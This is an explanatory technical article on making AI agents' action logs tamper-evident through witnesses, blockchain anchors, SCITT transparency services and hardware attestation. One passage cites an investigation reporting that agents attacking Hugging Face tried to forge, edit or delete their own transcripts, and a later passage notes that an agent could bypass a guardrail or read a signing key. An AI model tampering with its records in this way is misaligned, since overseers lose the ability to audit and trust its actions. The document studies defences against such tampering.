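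Gossip requires no trusted third party, but the company can choose recipients who are unlikely to talk to each other. In a related approach, one developer has customers compare what they receive with commitments the vendor made beforehand. In *Show HN*, a thread on the forum Hacker News, Brian Kuan, the developer of halo-record, replied as brian_kuan that this makes every customer a witness. But customers who keep their own checkpoints and never compare them with each other are no better protected against equivocation than the supplier and the auditor.

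### Witnesses that remember the last checkpoint

A witness makes the comparison on behalf of verifiers who do not know each other. *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, an open specification, defines how a log obtains a witness's signature, or *cosignature*. The operator sends its new checkpoint, the size of the last checkpoint this witness signed, and a consistency proof between the two. The witness then does the following:

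1. It checks that it knows the log and that the log's key signed the checkpoint.
2. It compares the stated old size with its own record.
3. It checks the consistency proof or, if the size has not changed, checks that the root is also the same.
4. It stores the new checkpoint.
5. It returns a cosignature with the time.

Suppose the witness has signed version A at eight records. The company's next request could be any of these:

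| Request | Witness's response |
|---|---|
| Version B with eight records | Refuses, because the size is the same and the root differs |
| Version B with a ninth record | Refuses, because no valid proof connects it to version A |
| Version B as the log's first checkpoint | Refuses, because it has already signed eight records |
| Version A with a ninth record | Signs |

An auditor who requires this witness's cosignature will therefore reject version B, even without knowing about the supplier. The witness doesn't need to see or interpret the records, but it must check and store each checkpoint in one uninterrupted step. Otherwise, two simultaneous requests could leave the older checkpoint stored, and the witness might then sign a fork.

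Some outside signatures don't involve this comparison. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, distinguishes witnesses that confirm continuity from services that only register or timestamp a checkpoint. Either can show that the checkpoint existed at a certain time, but a timestamping service would accept both forks. The draft also classifies a witness run by the log's own operator as only a replica.

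A witness identifies a log by its name and key, so the company could still submit version B under a new name, as the first checkpoint of a second log. The witness would have no earlier checkpoint for that log and would sign. *The Agent Record* (2026), another Internet-Draft without IETF endorsement, therefore forbids verifiers to treat a log as witnessed based on a first cosignature. It gives the same warning about a witness that has lost its stored state. Mih concedes that a witnessed log may not be the operator's only one. The auditor and the supplier both have to know which log the company committed to using.

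### How many witnesses must be honest

If a log has only one witness, verifiers have to trust that witness. *AIREP* (2026), a proposed protocol for evidence about AI decisions, points out that a compromised witness can sign conflicting checkpoints. Using several witnesses reduces this risk, but how much depends on how many cosignatures verifiers require.

Suppose there are n witnesses and every verifier requires q cosignatures. Two conflicting versions of the log need 2q cosignatures between them, so at least 2q − n witnesses must sign both, which an honest witness never does. Equivocation is therefore impossible if fewer than 2q − n witnesses are dishonest, or equivalently if at least 2(n − q) + 1 are honest.

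| Witnesses | Cosignatures required | Must be honest | May be offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Requiring cosignatures from two of three witnesses lets the log keep working when one witness is offline, but it doesn't protect against a dishonest witness. The company could send version A to one honest witness and version B to the other, then have the dishonest one sign both. Requiring all three cosignatures prevents this as long as one witness is honest, but the company then cannot obtain an acceptable checkpoint while any witness is offline.

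The calculation assumes that all verifiers use the same list of witnesses. If the supplier relies on one witness and the auditor on another, the company can show each witness a different version of the log, even if both witnesses are honest. *The Agent Record* claims that a rewritten log is detectable unless every witness colludes, but this is true only if somebody consults every witness.

### Witnesses operating in 2026

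The public witnesses that follow the open protocol grew out of Certificate Transparency and related logs. Most are still trial services. Google runs one witness for development and one for staging, the final testing stage before full service, and is still preparing a production witness. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* lists a testing and a staging witness, which the firm runs on a best-effort basis, and a production witness with no launch date. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes another staging witness from the developers of the Sunlight log software, who warn that it may well run into bugs.

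All three providers take their lists of logs from the Witness Network, where log operators apply for inclusion. Google and IPng Networks neither mention nor exclude agent logs, and a checkpoint has the same format whatever the records contain. An operator could therefore apply to list one log for the whole company. A separate log for every agent session would fit this process poorly, because each log has to be on the list before a witness will sign its checkpoints.

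Witness capacity also limits how often a log can obtain cosignatures. Judging by its name, the larger staging list used by IPng Networks allows for 40,000 logs and 100 requests per second. If all the logs were equally active, each could submit a checkpoint at most once every seven minutes or so. IPng Networks has tested its staging witness with up to 600 requests per second and 50,000 logs.

A few small services accept agent logs specifically. Halo-record, an open-source package for logging agent actions, can send checkpoints to an outside witness, which anyone may run. According to halo-record's documentation, the witness receives only the number of records and the latest hash in the chain. A hash chain has no short consistency proof, so the witness can store these values but cannot check whether a new hash extends the old one. The customer must recompute the chain from the records and compare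 it with every stored hash. This exposes a second version of the log if the witness holds hashes from the first, but the witness cannot refuse a fork when the operator submits it.

Kuan plans to fund his project with a hosted witness, which the documentation lists as in early access. Help Net Security points out that a witness run by a vendor proves nothing to that vendor's customer. A commenter in the Hacker News thread objected that no well-known organisation hosts a witness. Kuan agreed and asked whether an audit firm or a standards body should host one.

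Halo-record's documentation also describes the witness as a way to prove completeness. A witness that received a checkpoint covering some records can reveal that the operator later deleted them and rebuilt the chain. But Zhao shows that independent checkpoints do not reveal actions that nobody recorded.

Arcaeon advertises a free hosted witness for agent logs that stores each checkpoint as a commit, or saved change, in a public GitHub repository. Anyone who keeps a copy of the repository can detect a later rewrite of the witness's own history.

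The registry behind *The Agent Record* keeps agents' logs itself and has witnesses countersign its checkpoints every five minutes. It reports more than 600 agents, but no independent developer has yet rebuilt its verifier. A self-audit found that an arithmetic error would let the original verifier accept forged proofs for trees with more than 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) records. Outside reviewers found cases in which it checked a signature with a key taken from the file it was checking.

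### Anchoring on a public blockchain

A blockchain is a hash chain of blocks that many computers store and extend under shared rules. Anyone can read a public blockchain and, for a fee, add data to it. Changing an old block requires replacing every later one and getting the network to accept the replacements, which becomes harder as the chain grows.

An operator publishes anchors on the blockchain rather than the records themselves. *Building Trust in Autonomous Commerce* (2026), a proposal for recording transactions between companies' agents, includes in each anchor the Merkle root of a batch of records, the batch number, an identifier for the party that submitted it, and the blockchain's timestamp. The invoice run might be batch 1. If the company anchors version A but gives the auditor version B, the auditor can compute version B's root and see that it differs from the one anchored for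 batch 1. If the company anchors both versions under the same identity, everyone can see the conflict. Bindschaedler and colleagues treat the earlier anchor as valid and the later one as evidence of misbehaviour.

With a public blockchain, the verifier doesn't have to rely on a named witness being honest, but must trust the network to keep running and not to reverse blocks it has treated as final. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026), a position paper without experiments, recommends counting the anchor's time from the moment of finality. The anchor proves that the batch existed by then, but not when an action took place. Two anchors can also appear in the wrong order because one carried a higher fee or was delayed.

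The choice of blockchain affects trust and cost. *Building Trust in Autonomous Commerce* rates Bitcoin as more secure but more expensive than Ethereum and its *layer-2* chains, which process transactions separately and settle them on Ethereum in batches. On a layer-2 chain, a single operator called the sequencer often decides the order of transactions and could delay or refuse an anchor. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that users can then submit the transaction directly through Ethereum. Anchors already on the chain remain valid.

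### The Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues built the most thoroughly measured example for agents, a prototype called Agent Flight Recorder, in about 1,500 lines of Python. For each tool call, it records the proposed action, the policy checks, any human approval, what ran, what changed, the sources the agent had read, the software versions, and any agent that delegated the task. It leaves out the model's reasoning and stores payloads separately.

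The recorder links the records in a hash chain and divides them into batches, or *epochs*. It then builds a Merkle tree for each epoch. If M_t is the root of epoch t, the value it anchors is

R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1})

Each anchor depends on all earlier epochs, so a missing epoch leaves a visible gap. The prototype copies the last leaf when an epoch does not fill the tree, as with 100 records. A verifier should check the numbers in the records to rule out a duplicate, because the anchor does not include the epoch's record count.

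The tests used five configurations, each keeping the features of the one before. The first wrote ordinary JSON. The second used the structured format in deterministic CBOR, the third added a hash chain, the fourth added Merkle trees over epochs of 100 records, and the fifth added anchoring. For the speed measurements, Bindschaedler and colleagues generated artificial workloads of up to 10,000 tool calls and ran each configuration 30 times on one Apple computer. They ran the tampering tests only once, at ten positions in the log.

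| Configuration | Median time per record | 99th percentile | Bytes per record | Edits and deletions detected | Reordering detected | Forks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON | 20.3 µs | 30.7 µs | 272 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Structured format | 6.0 µs | 10.0 µs | 476 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hash chain | 48.2 µs | 76.8 µs | 477 | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Merkle trees | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
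| Anchoring | 47.6 µs | 30.0 ms | 512 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

According to the paper's abstract, the full system adds about 48 µs and 512 bytes to each record, but the table lists these amounts as totals. Plain logging already takes 20.3 µs and 272 bytes, so the full system adds about 27 µs and 240 bytes. Either overhead is negligible compared with a tool call that uses a network. The slowest 1% of records take much longer because the recorder builds a tree and signs a blockchain transaction at the end of each epoch. In a real deployment, the recorder could submit the transaction in the background.

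Bindschaedler and colleagues used little real agent data. They replayed five sessions of a coding agent, 38 events in total, and found that the full system added about 14 µs to a baseline of 2.4 µs. None of the events involved an approval or a delegation.

The hash chain's 90% detection rate assumes an intruder who does not recompute the later hashes. The Merkle configuration catches the change to the last record because it compares the record with a leaf hash stored when the epoch closed. An intruder who can also replace the stored leaf hashes would escape this check unless someone holds a root elsewhere. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that detecting truncation after a break-in also requires copies outside the machine.

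The experiment tested forks by anchoring one version of the log, making a second version with a separate recorder, and comparing the second version's roots with the anchors. All ten forks produced a mismatch. Anchoring was the only one of the five configurations to detect them, but it was also the only one with an outside copy of any root. A witness holding the same roots would have revealed the same mismatches. The experiment included no witnesses, timestamps or signed digests, so it cannot show that a blockchain detects forks better than they do.

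A separate test measured how easily investigators could find events. In a simulated attack, searching the plain log's text for policy checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. Searching the structured fields returned only the relevant one. This advantage comes from the structured format, not from hashing or anchoring. The researchers also wrote the queries themselves, for failures they had planted.

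To estimate the cost of anchoring, they made 100 transactions on Base Sepolia, a test version of the layer-2 chain Base. Each anchor used an average of 91,800 units of *gas*, Ethereum's measure of computing work. With ether at $2,500, they projected that anchoring 100,000 records in epochs of 100 would cost $2.30 on a layer-2 chain and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The 3,000-fold difference comes entirely from the assumed gas prices, which were 0.01 gwei on the layer-2 chain and 30 gwei on Ethereum (a gwei is a billionth of an ether). At 1 gwei, the same anchors would cost about $230 on Ethereum.

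### What the parties must agree beforehand

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that, of the methods they compare, only a public blockchain needs no prior agreement between the disputing parties. A timestamp or a transparency log, they say, requires the parties to have already accepted the same authority. With a blockchain, anyone who has the record and its proof can check the record against the anchor.

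Their own procedure qualifies this, because a verifier has to know which contract (the program on the blockchain that stores the roots) and which sender's account belong to the recorder. The operator publishes both through another channel, such as a signed document. If the company gives the supplier one account and the auditor another, it can anchor version A under the first and version B under the second. Both anchors are permanent, and both verifications succeed. This is the same trick as registering a second log with a witness, and it has the same remedy. The parties must learn the log's identity before the dispute begins, from a source that gives everyone the same answer.

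The parties also have to agree on how to obtain the evidence. The blockchain holds only a 32-byte root and a link to the previous root, so if the operator withholds record r5, the auditor has a commitment to r5 but cannot read it. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept this limitation and make their claim only about the medium that holds the commitment.

The narrower claim is reasonable. Two companies in different countries may have no timestamping authority that both trust, and a blockchain lets them avoid choosing one. For a company with a regular auditor, Bindschaedler and colleagues themselves expect a timestamping authority or transparency log to be cheaper and simpler.

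### The window between checkpoints

With all of these methods, an intruder can rewrite every record made since the last checkpoint that left the operator's control. Mih therefore forbids operators from claiming that these records are stronger than those in an unwitnessed log.

The length of this window depends on how often the operator pays to publish. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculated the trade-off for 100,000 records at a rate of one per second:

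| Records per anchor | Window | Layer-2 cost | Ethereum cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | $0.23 | $688.50 |

On a layer-2 chain, anchoring is cheap even with the shortest window. But agents rarely act at a steady rate. The invoice run has only eight records, so if the operator anchored every 100 records, r5 would remain unprotected until the agent had made another 92 calls, perhaps the next day. The operator could avoid this by publishing a checkpoint after 100 records or one minute, whichever comes first.

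An operator may also delay checkpoints to give itself time to alter records. Mih requires the operator to declare a maximum interval between checkpoints, so that a missing one serves as a warning. The operator can then backdate a record only within that interval plus the witness's response time. However, someone has to watch for missing checkpoints, and an outage of the blockchain or the witness would at first look the same as a deliberate delay.

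The window matters particularly if the agent might tamper with its own log. Brömme cites the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, into the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The investigators documented attempts by agents to forge, edit or delete parts of their transcripts. Outside checkpoints could have limited such changes only for records that were still unaltered when the checkpoint was made.

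Brömme suggests anchoring approvals and calls to outside systems immediately, and routine messages in periodic batches. In the invoice run, the executor could write its intent record for the payment, obtain a cosignature on a checkpoint that covers it, and only then contact the bank. The same checkpoint would also protect r0 to r4. An intruder who arrived after the payment could no longer remove the intent record, but could still falsify the completion record until the next checkpoint. Every payment would have to wait for a cosignature, and payments would stop whenever too few witnesses were available.

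## The IETF's SCITT transparency services for AI records

A witness stores a log's latest checkpoint but doesn't keep the records or check who wrote them. A transparency service verifies who signed a statement, adds the statement to its own Merkle-tree log, and returns a receipt, a signed proof that the log contains the statement. If the company in the invoice example registers r5 with an outside service on the day of the payment, the company can't later delete r5 from that log or deny having signed it.

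The IETF's design for these services is called SCITT, short for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust. In June 2026, the IETF published two of SCITT's three main documents as Proposed Standards, the first level of its standards track. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (RFC 9943; Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) defines the roles and rules. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (RFC 9942; Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) defines the format of receipts.

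The third document, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), describes how software submits statements and collects receipts. In August 2026 it was still a draft, awaiting final editing before publication as an RFC.

### From signed statement to receipt

To register r5, the company acts as the *issuer*:

1. It puts r5 in a COSE envelope, a standard package for signed data in the binary CBOR format. The envelope's header must name the issuer and the subject, which here could be the invoice agent. The company signs the header and the record together.
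2. It sends this signed statement to the transparency service.
3. The service verifies the signature and applies its *registration policy*, a set of conditions for accepting statements.
4. The service adds the statement to its log.
5. It returns a registration receipt or, if the log is slow, an address where the company can collect the receipt later.
6. The company attaches the receipt to the statement and gives both to the paper supplier.

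The receipt contains an inclusion proof and the service's signature on the root of the tree. The supplier computes the root from r5 and the proof, then checks the signature against that root. Steele and colleagues recommend leaving the root out of the receipt, because faulty software might otherwise check the signature against the supplied root without noticing that the proof yields a different one.

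The supplier can do all this offline with the service's public key. The API draft recommends that services keep their old public keys available for as long as anyone needs them to verify a receipt. A service can also issue a new receipt for an old statement under its current key, but only while it is still operating.

Birkholz and colleagues say that the service records when it added each statement, but neither RFC requires the receipt to include this time, so the supplier may have to ask the service for it. A company that wants to prove the date offline needs either a service that includes the time in its receipts or a separate timestamp.

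### What the service checks

| Question about r5 | Who answers it |
|---|---|
| Did an issuer the service recognises sign it? | The service must check |
| Does the header have the required fields? | The service must check |
| Does it meet the registration policy? | The service must check, but chooses the policy |
| Is the content in the right format? | The service may check |
| Did the agent pay €12,400 to the right account? | The issuer |
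| Did the issuer submit every payment? | The issuer |

A registration policy can be as loose as accepting every authenticated submission. The service must register the policy in its own log, along with the *trust anchors*, such as root certificates, that it uses to recognise issuers. It must also give auditors enough information to repeat its decisions, so an auditor could discover that a service had broken its published rules for a favoured customer.

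Birkholz and colleagues state that registration does not make a statement true, and that an issuer can submit some statements and withhold others. Yet they list, as one benefit for software buyers, a way to confirm that sources provide a "complete history of statements" about a component. That history can be complete only for the statements that issuers registered.

### From software releases to agent actions

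The architecture's main examples come from software supply chains. A software producer might register a list of the components in a release, the result of a malware scan, or the approval to publish. Customers can refuse software that lacks a receipt. Security researchers can examine the same release and register findings that contradict the producer's.

An agent's payment is different because nobody can examine it again later. The company that issues r5 is also the party under audit, and only the bank has independent knowledge of the transfer. SCITT lets several issuers make statements about the same subject, so the bank could register its own record of the payment for comparison. If it doesn't, the log contains only the company's record.

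Agents also produce far more records. The API draft warns that a log may take many seconds or longer to finalise an entry. A producer can wait that long before releasing software, but an agent would slow down badly if it waited after every tool call. The harness could collect receipts in the background, but it would then have to check that they arrive, because an outage or a rejected submission would leave a record unregistered.

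Birkholz and colleagues consider registering the same statement twice mostly harmless, since it only repeats what the issuer already said. But two entries for one payment could look like two transfers, so each record needs its own identifier.

Most agent records are also confidential, so the company can put a hash of r5 in the statement in place of the text, and sign that. If it signed the full text, the service would need that text to verify the signature. According to the IETF's *Final review in markdown*, a message from its editing process, a standard format for signing hashes this way is due to become RFC 9995. The hash should include a salt, as with other commitments to predictable data. Even then, the service can see which company registered something, for which agent and when.

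### Every action or one checkpoint per session

The company doesn't have to register each record. It could build a Merkle tree for each invoice run and register only the final checkpoint, or it could register only the actions that affect outsiders, such as the payment in r5 and the email in r7. For 1,000 invoice runs a day, the options compare as follows:

| Registered | Entries per day | Entries per year | What the supplier needs to verify r5 |
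|---|---|---|---|
| Every record | 8,000 | 2.9 million | r5 and its receipt |
| r5 and r7 only | 2,000 | 730,000 | r5 and its receipt |
| One checkpoint per run | 1,000 | 365,000 | r5, an inclusion proof from the company, the checkpoint and its receipt |

The saving from checkpoints grows with session length. The coding sessions studied by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a median of 59 actions, so one checkpoint would replace 59 entries in a typical session. Receipts also take up space. In a service's log of a million entries, a receipt has up to 20 hashes and a signature. That is about 700 bytes, roughly the size of a record in Sharif's format.

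Checkpoints also hide the number and timing of the agent's actions from the service. But the company can alter r5 until the run ends, and if a run crashes before its checkpoint, none of its records have outside protection. Registering only r5 and r7 protects them sooner but leaves the approval in r4 open to later changes, unless r5 contains a hash that commits to it.

Registering an extra checkpoint just before each payment, as with a witness, would bring the total to 2,000 entries a day, the same as registering r5 and r7.

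### Emirdag's profile for agent execution

SCITT services accept any kind of content, so companies still need to agree on what a statement about an agent contains. Several developers have proposed *profiles*, which add rules for this to the general standard. The profiles described here are individual submissions that the IETF has not endorsed.

*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) makes the operator the issuer and gives the log to an *evidence custodian*, which must be independent of the operator and have no financial or operational interest in the agent's behaviour. Emirdag works for the company VERIDIC. The draft dates from April 2026 and expires on 15 October unless Emirdag renews it. It has no section on implementations or costs.

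The operator must create one record for every *material action*, which includes any action that transfers value, changes a legal obligation, accesses regulated data, produces a decision that materially affects someone, or commits an outside system to something that is hard to undo. In the invoice run, r5 clearly qualifies. The email in r7 probably does too, because Emirdag recommends treating any autonomous action with externally observable consequences as material. The mailbox search in r0 might qualify if the mailbox contains regulated personal data. Two companies could therefore register different numbers of records for identical runs and both believe they had followed the profile.

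For r5, the record would include:

- the type *payment_execution*
- identifiers for the company, the agent and the session, with the model and software versions
- hashes of the input, the outcome, and each tool call's input and output
- the times when the agent acted and when the logging software captured the action
- references to the policies that applied
- optionally, a hash of the model's reasoning and the permissions the agent used

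A field for external references could hold the bank's confirmation number, which would help a verifier ask the bank about the payment.

The signed header also contains a sequence number and the hashes that link the record to the previous one, so the custodian can check the chain without reading the record's content. The profile's registration policy requires an intact chain, times in order, and no gaps in the sequence. This is stricter than basic SCITT, which doesn't require statements to arrive in any particular order.

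Emirdag wants omissions from the evidence to be detectable, but the sequence check detects only some of them. If the company numbers r5 and then doesn't submit it, the custodian sees a gap. There is no gap if the company never creates a record of the payment, a limitation of any chain of receipts. The company could also run the payment under another agent identifier, which would have its own chain.

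A crash could cause the same gap in the evidence by accident. Each record needs a hash of the outcome, so the company can't finish the record for r5 until the bank replies. But Emirdag defines separate types for initiating and executing a payment, and a developer could use them as intent and completion records.

The profile also lets the operator remove sensitive values before signing. A *redaction receipt* inside the record stores the SHA-256 hash of each removed value and names the policy that required its removal. The format has no field for a salt, so a redacted amount or email address can still be guessed from its hash.

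### Other proposals

*An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026) also covers actions that did not succeed. A Capsule records whether the action was executed, was blocked or denied, ended in an error, or timed out. It distinguishes a request the agent sent from an effect someone observed, so the company could record the payment request before it knew whether the bank had paid. Separate records show whether the action was permitted.

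*AAC Selective Disclosure* (2026), a companion draft, points out that a company must disclose a Capsule's whole payload or withhold all of it. Working software was hard to find at first. PyPI's *recent updates for agent-action-capsule* (2026) shows that the Python package published in June only reserved the name, with "implementation to follow". In July, the IETF posted several statements from Mih about intellectual property rights related to the draft, so developers should check whether they need a licence.

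*A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records* (2026), by Munoz of Keel API, covers the decision before an action. A signed *permit* records whether the policy allowed, denied or challenged a request, and it commits to the exact bytes of that request. A verifier with both the permit and the request could therefore detect that the company obtained a permit for €12,400 and then sent a request for €21,400. *Pre-Exec AI Auth SCITT Profile* (2026), which gives the scope of this work, pairs permits with later closure records and refers to a separate profile by Kamimura for refusals.

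The SCITT profile for action receipts by Toraman, who works for NordenSoft, relies on registration to expose equivocation as well as deleted receipts.

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a format for recording whole sessions, including messages and tool calls. Two of its authors also worked on the SCITT standards. As with a single receipt, a signature on a session record can't prove that the record matches what the agent did, although slides for an IETF meeting claim that the format gives cryptographic proof that "recorded = actual behavior".

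### The AIVS bundle

*AIVS* (Stone, 2026) instead packages a session in a single file that a company could email. Despite its name, the Agentic Integrity Verification Standard is only an individual draft from the firm SwarmSync.AI. The file contains a hash-chained log, a description of the session, a public key, an optional signature, and a Python script that checks the rest. Registration with a SCITT service is also optional. Stone mentions a reference implementation.

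The March 2026 version has a serious flaw. The hash of each log entry covers seven fields:

hash = H(row number : session : action type : tool : cost : time : previous hash)

The hash doesn't cover the inputs, the outputs or any error message. Someone could change the account number in r5's inputs, and both the hash chain and the signature would still verify. Stone acknowledges that the hash excludes outputs so that software can shorten them, but also claims that the bundle shows that no action was modified.

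The verification script creates two more risks. It comes from the company under audit, which could supply a script that always reports success, so a verifier should use an independent copy. The script also needs an extra package to check the signature, because Python's standard library can't check the type AIVS uses. If the verifier hasn't installed that package, the script skips the signature and can still report success.

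Registering a hash of the entire archive would cover the missing fields from that moment on. The supplier could then detect a later change to the account number, even though Stone's check would not.

### Two versions of the log, two services

Suppose the company registers both version A of its log, with the payment, and version B, without it. If both are in the same service's log, anyone who can search that log by issuer and subject will find both. Ordinary timestamps don't make this search possible. However, SCITT lets an issuer replace an earlier statement with a new one on the same subject, so the company could present version B as a correction. Readers could tell from the order of registration which version came first, but not which is true.

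The company could also register each version with a different service. Each receipt would be valid, and neither service would have broken any rule. As with witnesses, the supplier and the auditor have to agree in advance which service counts, and reject statements without its receipt.

A dishonest service could itself keep two logs and show them to different verifiers. Birkholz and colleagues require services to prevent this, and Emirdag writes that SCITT guarantees two verifiers can't see different versions of an agent's records. But Birkholz and colleagues leave the method open, and receipts need only contain an inclusion proof. Proofs that one state of the log extends an earlier one are optional. Auditors with access to the log can compare receipts with its contents, but a service for confidential agent records would probably restrict that access. Outside witnesses could compensate by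 cosigning the service's checkpoints.

### Who would run a service and what it would cost

The architecture doesn't require the service to be independent of the issuer. A company could run one for its own agents, and the receipts would follow the standard, but they would give a customer little more assurance than the company's own signed checkpoints. A service run by an audit firm, an industry association, an insurer or a cloud provider would be more convincing. The operator would have to protect its signing key for years. If someone stole the key, Birkholz and colleagues would allow the service to roll its log back to a point before the theft, and the company might have to register again any records added after that point.

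None of these proposals includes a measured cost, but Valsorda's figure of $10,000 a year for a certificate log is a rough guide to what the machines would cost. If 100 companies each registered every record from 1,000 invoice runs a day, they would add 292 million entries a year, far fewer than the largest certificate logs hold. Split evenly, Valsorda's figure would come to $100 a year per company. An agent service would also have to verify its customers' identities, protect confidential data and accept some legal liability, which could easily cost more than the machines.

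A shared service would let auditors use the same software for many companies, which is a good reason to prefer SCITT over a private format. But verifiers would get most of the benefit, while the operators would probably pay the fees. A custodian that depends on those fees has a reason to be lenient with its customers, even if it has no interest in how their agents behave, as Emirdag requires.

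## Trusted hardware that attests the software writing the log

A transparency service checks who signed a record, but not which program produced it. The company in the invoice example could alter its harness to pay one account and record another, then sign and register the false r5 as usual. Sokolov (2026) points out in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* that a signature shows that a record was signed with a key the agent's software holds, but does not identify that software.

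Some processors can narrow this gap by running a program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area that the machine's owner cannot read or change even with full control of the operating system. These processors also sign a statement of which program they loaded. If the logger runs in a TEE, an auditor can use this statement to check remotely that the company used a published version of the logger.

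### How remote attestation works

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the IETF's general architecture for such checks. The machine being checked, called the *attester*, produces evidence about its own software. A *verifier* assesses the evidence, and a *relying party* uses the result to decide whether to trust the machine. An auditor can be both verifier and relying party, but the paper supplier would probably leave the assessment to a specialist service.

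For the invoice agent's logger, the procedure could run as follows:

1. The logger's developer publishes its source code and the hash of the finished build.
2. When the company starts the logger, the processor hashes the software it loads into the TEE. This hash is the measurement, m.
3. The auditor sends a random number, N, called a nonce.
4. The processor signs m and N with an attestation key that the company cannot extract.
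5. The auditor checks the signature with certificates that lead back to the manufacturer, then compares m with the published hash and N with the number sent.

Ideally, the auditor compiles the source code and computes the expected measurement independently. This works only if the same source always compiles to the same bytes. Otherwise, the auditor has to trust the developer's claim that the published hash was computed from the published code.

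Many computers also have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component that signs measurements but does not isolate a program. During start-up, other software feeds it the hash of each component, and the TPM updates a register:

p_new = H(p_old ‖ m_i)

The measurements form a hash chain, so the final value depends on every component and the order in which they loaded. But as Birkholz and colleagues note, a TPM does not collect the measurements itself, so the auditor also has to trust whatever supplies them.

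The supplier can receive a verdict in two ways. The company can get a signed verdict from a verification service and show it to all its suppliers, which Birkholz and colleagues compare to carrying a passport. Or the supplier can forward the company's evidence to a service of its own choice, much as an employer orders a background check. This takes more work, but the supplier does not depend on a service the company picked.

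### Binding the log to the measured program

The evidence so far identifies a program but no particular log. To connect them, the logger creates its signing key inside the TEE and has the processor include a hash of the public key, pk, in the signed evidence:

E = Sign(m ‖ H(pk ‖ N))

TEEs reserve space in their evidence for data of this kind. The logger then signs every record with the matching private key. To check r5, the supplier needs the record, pk, N and E:

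1. Verify the processor's signature on E and the manufacturer's certificates.
2. Compare m with the measurement of the published logger.
3. Recompute H(pk ‖ N) and compare it with the value in E.
4. Use pk to verify the logger's signature on r5.

If every check succeeds, r5 came from the published logger, unless someone extracted its key. The company cannot sign a replacement r5 with a different program, because it never holds the private key. This assumes that the logger has no function for exporting the key. Attestation would succeed even if it had one, so someone has to check the source code.

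The hardware can instead attest each result separately. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) put a hash of the user's input and the agent's response in the attestation evidence, which ties the response directly to the measured program. Each attestation took about 98 milliseconds to produce, so a thousand records would take about 98 seconds. With an attested key, the logger needs one attestation and a thousand ordinary signatures, which would take about two seconds in total at Sharif's estimate of 2 milliseconds per record.

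A nonce N shows that the processor signed the evidence E after someone chose N. This helps an auditor who is present when the run starts, but not one who arrives later. For later auditors, the company could use a witness's latest cosignature as N and then have an outside authority timestamp E. This would show that the processor signed E between the cosignature and the timestamp.

The verification software must also reject evidence with an old nonce. Otherwise, a company can modify its logger and keep presenting evidence it obtained before the change. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) reports a weakness of this kind in Veraison, a widely used open-source verifier.

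Attestation does not make the times in the log reliable either. Birkholz and colleagues note that many TEEs have no clock of their own and cannot rely on a clock outside the TEE. A logger that works correctly could therefore give r5 whatever date the operator has set on the machine.

### What the logger can observe

Suppose the company puts only the logger in the TEE and leaves the harness outside. The harness can then report that it paid the supplier's account when it actually paid a different one. The logger signs this false report, and attestation still succeeds because the logger ran the published code.

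It is better to put the harness in the TEE as well, because the same program then sends and records the payment request. The encrypted connection to the bank must also end inside the TEE, or the company could change the account number after the request leaves the harness. If the harness stays outside, an attested gateway could send and record the requests instead.

The company may still have the bank password on another computer. It could use an ordinary program there to make a second payment, which the attested log would not record. The harness can record only what the bank or the company's database returned, even for the eight calls it makes itself, and the company controls the database.

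The measurement also does not show whether the code is correct. If the published logger drops records when the disk is full, every copy has the same measurement and the same fault. For example, Jin and colleagues' system proves that a *guardrail*, a program that checks an agent's inputs and outputs, ran before the agent answered. One of the guardrails they tested caught only 54% of unsafe content, so a valid attestation could accompany an unsafe answer. They warn developers not to advertise the attestation as proof of safety.

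An agent that can run arbitrary commands inside the TEE may be able to bypass the guardrail or, in a logging system, read the signing key. Jin and colleagues suggest letting the developer load only prompts and other non-executable material after measurement. The invoice agent's shell and browser would then have to run outside the TEE, with only their requests passing through it.

### AMD, Intel, AWS and Nvidia

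| Hardware | What the evidence measures | Whom the auditor must trust |
|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP | Initial contents of a virtual machine | AMD and all the software in the virtual machine |
| Intel TDX | Initial contents of a virtual machine, plus later measurements that its software adds | Intel and all the software in the virtual machine |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | The enclave image, including its operating system kernel and application | AWS and the software in the image |
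| Nvidia confidential GPUs | The GPU's identity, firmware and security settings | Nvidia, the maker of the processor's TEE and the software that uses the GPU |

SEV-SNP and TDX protect an entire virtual machine, so developers can move existing software into one with few changes. The disadvantage is that more code could contain a flaw. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, contrast TDX, where users have to trust the whole guest operating system, with Intel's older SGX, which can isolate a single program with a small supporting library. TDX users also have to protect the disk themselves. The initial measurement does not cover a logger that the virtual machine later loads from disk, unless the measured software checks the logger before running it.

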